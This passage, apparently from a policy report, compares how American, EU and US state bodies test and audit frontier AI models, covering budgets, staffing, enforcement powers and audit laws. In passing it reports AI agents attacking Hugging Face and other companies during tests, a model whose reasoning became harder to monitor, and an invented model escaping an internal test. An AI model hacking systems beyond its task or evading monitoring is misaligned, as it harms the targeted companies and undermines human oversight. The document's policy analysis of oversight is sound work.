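Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that the administration is presenting model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Britain also moved its institute closer to the prime minister in 2026, but the institute has kept publishing, so outsiders have some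 chance of noticing if its work changes.

### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Over those three years the models became much more capable, and the centre also took on the work on foreign systems.

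A budget of $10 million a year would pay for roughly 20 specialists, assuming each costs $250,000 in pay and overheads and half the budget goes on computing and everything else. The real costs may differ, but on a team this small, a handful of resignations could end a line of testing. On the same assumptions, $20 million would pay for 40 specialists and $100 million for 200.

The centre has lost staff, though the Associated Press gives no number. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that recruiting people into government is difficult, and that recruiting testing experts, who could easily earn more at a private company, is even harder. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service, and said that this would take money.

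Short tours could attract people who would never accept a permanent government job and who have recent knowledge of how companies build models. But the centre would lose experience each time someone left. Suppose it has 40 specialists and each needs six months to become fully useful. With two-year tours, it would have to replace 20 people a year, and about ten would be learning the job at any time. Four-year tours would halve both numbers. Slow hiring would make the shorter tours worse, since posts would stand empty between one person and the next.

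Short tours also raise the risk of regulatory capture, since testers will soon be looking for another employer. The centre could bar them from testing a former or likely future employer's models, but with 20 specialists and only a few leading developers, it might have nobody left to run the test. Recruiting from industry can also cause trouble if politicians hold a person's old employer against him, as the case of the director who lost his job in April shows.

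CAISI does not seem likely to get more money soon. According to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, Congress passed a temporary measure that keeps federal agencies at current funding levels until 11 December 2026. But Kratsios agreed in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and members of both parties have said much the same.

### What H.R. 9363 would settle

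H.R. 9363, a bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a basis in law for the first time. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money through separate appropriations.

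Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, saying the centre would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, though the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget because the centre is short of specialists.

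The bill then stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine several for a vote in December. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will take control on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.

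Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before that date, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a 24 November article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The article reports funding of $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, which doesn't match H.R. 9363 as the committee approved it. It may be describing the wider package that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts.

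The centre's prospects now depend partly on a dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft combined a legal basis for the centre with much more controversial limits on those laws. They later split the draft into separate bills. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which sets safety rules for the largest models, and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If congressional leaders recombine the bills, the measure on the centre could fail because its sponsors disagree about state law, even though nobody on the committee opposed it.

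A new Congress could easily revive the bill, since Democrats on the committee supported it and some wanted to spend more. But Trump will still be president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

Rival bills would also give much of the power over AI developers to other bodies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. MeriTalk describes another that would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, review models before release.

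| Bill | Who would examine or direct developers | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Puts the centre into law and authorises $20 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent verification organisations | Published information, plans for severe risks, incident reports and outside review |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department | Access before release for 30 days, with a possible 30 more; release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
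| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Companies must be able to shut their systems down; the department can order them to do so after an incident |

Congress could pass both H.R. 9363 and the American AI Security Act, which would make the centre permanent but have the NSA do the reviews that decide whether a company can release a model. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the second bill with a Republican colleague, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument supports government testing, but it doesn't favour a civilian agency over the NSA.

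### Would a statute fix the purpose?

A law that only established the centre would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The White House could still have forced out the director, stopped the reports and told staff to answer to Cairncross. Under such a law, a president acting alone could not abolish the centre, and officials could not easily rename it if the law gave its name. H.R. 9363 would itself rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI but replacing "Standards" with "Security".

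Congress would have to write more specific provisions to prevent those things. A duty to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, with dangerous details removed, would have made the June instruction illegal. A fixed term would make it harder to dismiss the director within days, although presidents often contest limits on their power to remove officials. A clause making the director answerable only to the head of NIST would block the reported move to the White House. Each provision would also make it harder for a well-meaning administration to respond quickly to a new threat.

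Even a detailed list of tasks leaves room to choose among them. If Obernolte is right that $20 million would not cover the centre's responsibilities, its managers would have to neglect some, and whoever influences the managers would decide which. Funding can change what a body does even if its legal purpose stays the same, as with the FDA's fees. Congress could require CAISSI to test both American and Chinese models but provide enough money for only one of these jobs.

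Congress could limit this by assigning a minimum share of the budget to each task, or by requiring the centre to report what it left undone. Such rules would protect the stated purpose only while Congress provided the money and checked the reports. Still, changing a statute takes a vote in both chambers, which is much slower and more public than an instruction from the White House.

### An accord without a clear supervisor

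On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, reproduces its four commitments. Each company would:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use. These controls would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and would prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
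2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditor.

These commitments are sensible, though limited. An engineer who found a problem could report it to the board without going through the manager in charge of the launch, and an outside auditor might catch what the internal team missed. They also respond to a recent failure, since the accord came two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

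Their main weakness is the lack of a common standard. RedState's columnist, who worked for 30 years in regulated medical industries, noticed that the accord does not specify what the standards will be. An auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company itself decides what they should achieve. Suppose one company designs a control to block 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and another designs one to block 60 per cent. If both controls perform as designed, both companies can pass, though the second lets through 40 times as many attempts.

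The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under the accord itself. The Associated Press points out that companies can also limit what independent evaluators see, or do without them. Another law might occasionally help, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had would therefore risk FTC action. This would not help if the audit was genuine but shallow, or if the company quietly stopped having one.

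It isn't clear who in government should check that the companies keep their promises. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. According to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The force will oversee the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. That could include supervising the accord, but the announcement does not assign it that job.

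CAISSI would be a natural choice to set a common test for the auditors, since it belongs to a standards agency and already knows the companies. It would need more staff and permission to publish, and nobody has announced either. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the accord.

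## The European Union: strong legal powers and a small expert unit

The European Union's AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and open its model to testers, and the developer risks a fine if it refuses. Neither the British nor the American institute can do this. The office opened in 2024 as a publicly funded part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its main task comes from a statute, the AI Act, so a commissioner cannot change it by announcement, the way Lutnick changed the American centre's. But the unit that oversees the most advanced models has only about 38 people, who have to decide which of several very different risks to examine first.

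### What the office can do to a model provider

The Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For the first year the office could only talk to companies about all this. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers of enforcement, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence of escalating steps:

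1. **Demand documents (Article 91).** The office can ask for technical documentation, reports on the model and other evidence of compliance. Mondaq adds that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents aren't enough, or a panel of outside scientists formally warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
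3. **Request measures (Article 93).** The office can require a provider to meet its obligations or add safeguards. In an extreme case it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.
4. **Fine the provider (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

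Article 101 sets one maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, for all these breaches by model providers, including withholding documents or access. Mondaq gives the same figure, but Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. According to Mondaq, the lower figures apply to AI system providers that mislead the authorities. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might accept the smaller fine to keep testers out.

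The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says that the office may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient. Such talks are quick, but when there is no news for a month, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed its problems or the office didn't press it.

### The first requests

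The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he may have seen the requests.

One set of requests went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office asked how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they secure the physical infrastructure it runs on and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question could make voluntary testing more useful, because a developer can ignore a British tester's findings but can't safely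 ignore the EU when it asks what the developer did about them.

The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material or joined the informal talks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said not every leading developer received the security questions, because the Commission had already held close talks with some. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

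The requests seem to be the furthest the office has gone with its formal powers. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of hers, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

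It is too early to call the office timid. Christoph compares it with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. The team also had more staff than the office, and years of experience enforcing competition law.

The Commission also has a political reason for caution. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. More staff would help the office build a stronger case against an American developer but wouldn't make the Commission more willing to bring it.

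### Counting the staff

Published figures for the size of the safety unit range from 36 to more than 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts it at 36. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reports 37 officials in the unit, which the Commission calls A3. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the unit had 38. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. All four figures appear to describe the same team, and a few arrivals and departures could explain the differences.

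The whole office has about 145 staff in six teams. Besides the safety staff, 34 people work on regulation and compliance, so about half the office works on neither safety nor compliance.

According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed adding 38 staff to the office, and the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office with 38 additional people, who would begin monitoring companies. The safety unit currently has 38 staff too, but the new staff would be for the office's enforcement work in general.

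People who call the office too small cite targets of 160 or 200 staff, but 160 refers to two different targets. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the whole office to 160, including people who promote the use of AI. By July 2026 it was still about 15 short. The other target comes from a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites. It recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

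Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer. The two units now have 72 people between them, and would have 110 if every proposed post went to them.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Transformer found the office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Those salaries are good in most professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

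A bigger budget alone would not solve the office's staffing problem. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under informal pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the office could hire more people. Many of those experts prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. The British institute, which is freer to hire foreigners, recruited at least two of the office's staff in 2025.

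The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, also managed the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser also stayed empty for a long time. Applications closed in December 2024, and in July 2026 the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems.

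Petropoulos and Reddel warned early on, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, that the office would struggle to attract specialists without a well-qualified scientific adviser. The warning was reasonable, but the unit recruited good people during the vacancies, including an Oxford researcher, a Google employee and a scientist from the British institute. An experienced official may also be a better head than critics expected, since the unit's decisions must now be able to survive a challenge in court. The long delay is harder to defend than either appointment, because the unit spent most of its preparation time under a temporary manager.

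### How many models could the unit test?

The number of evaluations the unit can complete in a year is roughly the number of evaluators times the weeks each works, divided by the person-weeks one evaluation takes. Apart from the unit's size, these inputs are assumptions.

Suppose 20 of the 38 people test models, while the others handle legal work, company documents and management. The 20 evaluators, each working 42 weeks a year, provide 840 person-weeks. A thorough evaluation takes eight people ten weeks, or 80 person-weeks. A quick check takes three people four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. Seven leading developers each release four major models or updates a year, 28 in all.

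| Evaluators | Person-weeks a year | Thorough evaluations | Or quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, in the present unit | 840 | 10.5 | 70 |
| 40, if all 38 proposed posts went to the unit | 1,680 | 21 | 140 |
| 80, or half of Pour Demain's 160 | 3,360 | 42 | 280 |

On these assumptions, the unit could quickly check all 28 releases but thoroughly evaluate little more than a third of them. It would need about 54 evaluators to evaluate them all thoroughly.

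Even 10.5 evaluations a year is optimistic, because 20 people can form only two complete teams of eight. Two teams would finish about eight evaluations a year. If three companies released models in the same week, the third model would wait ten weeks, and its developer might have replaced it by then.

The least certain input is the time per evaluation. If automated tests halved it, the unit could complete as many extra evaluations as it would by doubling its evaluators. If a company gave slow or incomplete access, the time could easily double. In such cases, firmly using the power to demand access would save staff time as well as produce better evidence.

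The Act doesn't require the office to test every release. Eight thorough evaluations a year might be enough if the unit chose the right eight and used documents to supervise the rest. But recent amendments also made the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own model and for AI within very large online platforms. Since 2 December it has also helped national authorities enforce a ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Other teams can do some of this work, but a small office will sometimes have to move people from one task to another.

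### Borrowed experts and their other employers

The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in 2026 to advise the office and national authorities. Members serve for two years and advise on systemic risks, testing methods and which models the strictest rules should cover, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They can also trigger an evaluation by issuing a formal alert, and the office can appoint them to carry out evaluations.

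The panel contributes more to the office through its members' knowledge than through the hours they can work. If each member spent two weeks a year on evaluations, the total would be 120 person-weeks, enough for one and a half thorough evaluations. But a specialist in biological weapons could save the unit months of work by telling it which test results to worry about.

The office can add labour by hiring contractors. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. Anthropic offered it access to the Mythos model, and in September a Commission spokesman said the agency was among the bodies testing recent models, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

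Many of the people best able to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on AI safety, came from Google. A former member of the unit had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor. This experience helps them ask better questions, and there is no sign that either man favoured a former employer.

Outside experts pose a greater risk of conflicts of interest than permanent staff because they can keep other clients while they work for the Commission. A testing firm might evaluate a model for the EU in March and bid for work from its developer in June. Even if nobody pressured the firm, it would know that a harsh report could lead the developer to hire someone else.

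Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. These rules cover a member's current consultancy work but not a job she hopes to get later. The Commission could bar contractors from working for a developer for a year after examining its model. However, Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin, and a strict ban might leave the office with no bidders. Even with a ban, the office would need enough expertise of its own to check a contractor's work, as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed.

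### Which risks should come first?

The Act gives the office a broad purpose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A unit that can complete perhaps eight thorough evaluations a year can't give all of these equal attention.

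Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article, she says enforcement should cover the full range of risks rather than follow the headlines.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should start more narrowly, by concentrating its few people on the providers of the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as one starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing visible had gone wrong yet. In October Virkkunen said that the risks were at present mainly in cybersecurity.

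There is a good case for starting there, because AI agents had broken into real companies that summer and a capable attacker can do damage across borders within hours. Other public bodies can also deal with discrimination or harm to children. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose work Uuk summarises, regards the Digital Services Act as the main framework for the risks that ChatGPT's design and use pose to fundamental rights, elections and minors.

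That division of labour has gaps, however. Böswald points out that the Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how developers build or train a model. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including some that police use, until December 2027 at the earliest. If the unit leaves rights to other bodies before then, those bodies may not yet be able to act. Lazaro Cabrera's warning therefore seems right for now, even if cyberattacks deserve the largest share of the unit's work.

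Recruitment may already have influenced what the unit examines. Virkkunen told Parliament that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are probably better prepared to ask how a company prevents the theft of its model, which the first requests covered, than to find out whether the model gives worse advice to people with foreign names. The unit could correct for this by reserving, say, two of its eight evaluations for manipulation and rights, and by hiring social scientists and lawyers to do them.

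The office as a whole also has to promote AI. Petropoulos and Reddel question whether it makes sense to combine innovation, safety and regulation in one organisation when these aims often conflict. Abate's advisory role, for example, covers innovation and adoption as well as testing. The statute protects the office's purpose from sudden change, but that purpose includes conflicting goals.

### Enforcing standards that companies wrote

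A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission approved. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests for information.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code leaves too much to the companies. The code names the stages of development at which a company must disclose something, but the company largely decides what is relevant and how to describe it. The office then checks the company against criteria that the company helped to define.

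One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a capability test, the tester can't tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. A model that completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50 has a success rate of 80 per cent if refusals count as successes, 60 per cent if the tester leaves them out, and 30 per cent if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but another company could choose differently and make its model appear much less dangerous.

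Better science might settle what the model could do, but it can't settle every such question. In Martino Lena's next example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway and relied mainly on its good behaviour as the safeguard. Even with better science, someone would still have to decide how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

She proposes that the office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such choices. Each company would have to say what it chose and why, but the office would not prescribe the answer. The office could then ask companies with unusual answers to explain them. A small staff could manage this, since much of the information is already in public reports. Companies might give vague answers, but those would be easier to spot next to a competitor's clear one.

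The office still has some power in the meantime. According to tportal, Delescluse has said that the Commission has ways to make companies use the most advanced methods for evaluating their models. That could improve the tests, but it wouldn't settle what result a model needs to pass.

### Before a model reaches the market

Accounts also differ on how early the office can intervene. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk, the Act generally exempts testing done before release. On that reading, it is unclear whether the office could enforce the Act over the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

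Both accounts may be partly right. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and the office can use the notice to begin talks before the launch. In the earlier invented example, the office would hear about Larkfield's model, Heron, and could ask about its safeguards. But if Heron escaped during an internal test, Larkfield could argue that the Act didn't cover the test. The office might also struggle to apply the Act to a model that a company used only in-house and never offered for sale in Europe.

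To close this gap, an October paper from Hungary called for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could slow or stop the development of a dangerous model, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the paper would require independent evaluators to be present in frontier laboratories. The evaluators would have security clearance, and each country would have a contact point for cases where a provider lost control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

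An inspector inside a laboratory could see a test go wrong on the day it happened, instead of reading about it weeks later in the company's account. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to host outside evaluators, but an EU team with a legal right to be there would not depend on that promise.

The plan would need a new law, because Article 93 gives the power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but not to halt its development. It would also need 28 inspectors to place four at each of seven companies, which is almost three-quarters of the present safety unit. Most of the companies are American, and the White House might object to European officials who could stop their work. It reportedly asked two of the companies to withhold models from Britain's institute. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, also wants an international agreement, which would be a firmer basis for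 inspections than the threat of losing European sales.

Other governments support parts of the idea. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for an EU plan to respond to serious incidents. At a ministers' meeting on 1 December, Germany put more weight on catching up in developing advanced models, and Poland on investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

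Inspectors who spend months beside a company's engineers may also begin to share the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable. Moving inspectors between companies every six months would help, but they would then have to learn a new laboratory's systems each time, and a unit of 38 would have very few people to cover for them while they did so.

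## US state laws: requiring audits before an audit profession exists

In 2026, while Congress was still debating who should check AI developers, three states passed their own laws. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will register AI auditors and officially designate some of them, but it won't require any developer to use one. New York created an office to supervise developers, but its law doesn't cover audits. Illinois and California rely on private auditors hired by the developers, and few people are qualified to do the work yet. None of the three laws sets up a public testing laboratory like Britain's.

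### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws mostly relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves. The new law adds independent verification.

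The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. A start-up with an equally capable model and revenue of $400 million would not need an audit.

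From 1 January 2028 these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The definition does not cover discrimination against tenants or job applicants, so the legislature has given these audits quite a narrow purpose.

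The audit duty starts on the same day. Each year the company chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require her to read it on its premises without taking notes.

The auditor's signed report says whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and describes the evidence the auditor used. It also names everyone who worked on the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

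The standard is the weakest part of the audit requirement. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models, but the company decides what to promise on each. It can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes strict, precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI safety does not yet have an equivalent that the whole field accepts.

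The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers. The EU's maximum fine for model providers is at least 3 per cent of turnover.

The state receives the same kind of redacted report as the public. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. The Act protects any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters expected officials might obtain one. But the provisions on audits don't require a company to hand over the unredacted report. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, if the redacted copy contained enough to justify suing.

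Two existing bodies will read these reports: the attorney general's office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act doesn't require either to hire AI specialists. But it lets the emergency agency charge large developers the cost of administering the law, so the agency could hire some without waiting for a bigger state budget.

### California's two laws on auditors

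California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both bills changed considerably before they passed, and some summaries still describe provisions that legislators dropped. According to a California State Senate analysis, under an early version of SB 813 private organisations would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care", and the attorney general could not have modified those organisations' plans. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, according to the California State Assembly.

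The enacted law has no commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. Qualifying will mean that the agency considers the auditor expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests, metrics and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

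A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but its fee can't depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to send its findings.

SB 813 explicitly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Hiring one may give a developer some help in court if its model harms someone, but does not shield it from liability, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

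AB 1405 regulates auditors whether or not they have the designation. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To join, an auditor pays a fee and submits its qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the register must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement.

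The law's rules on independence are more detailed than Illinois's. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build. A firm can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company soon afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

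The auditor gives its report to the company. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, which would help a board decide how much to trust the audit. But the company doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state. If someone complains about an auditor, the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 also forbids auditors from punishing employees who report violations, and these employees may be the agency's best source of information.

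The agency told legislators in 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the final version cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors covered it equally through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a university group. The law caps total fees at the scheme's reasonable cost but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

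Illinois and California have not coordinated their timetables. The first Illinois developers will need auditors from the day California's designation criteria are due, a year before California's register takes effect. The register also seems meant for audits under California law, so a firm that audits only for Illinois may never have to join it.

### New York's office without auditors

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original proposal would have required a third party to review each developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final Act does not. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and how far they were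 involved in assessing a new model, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

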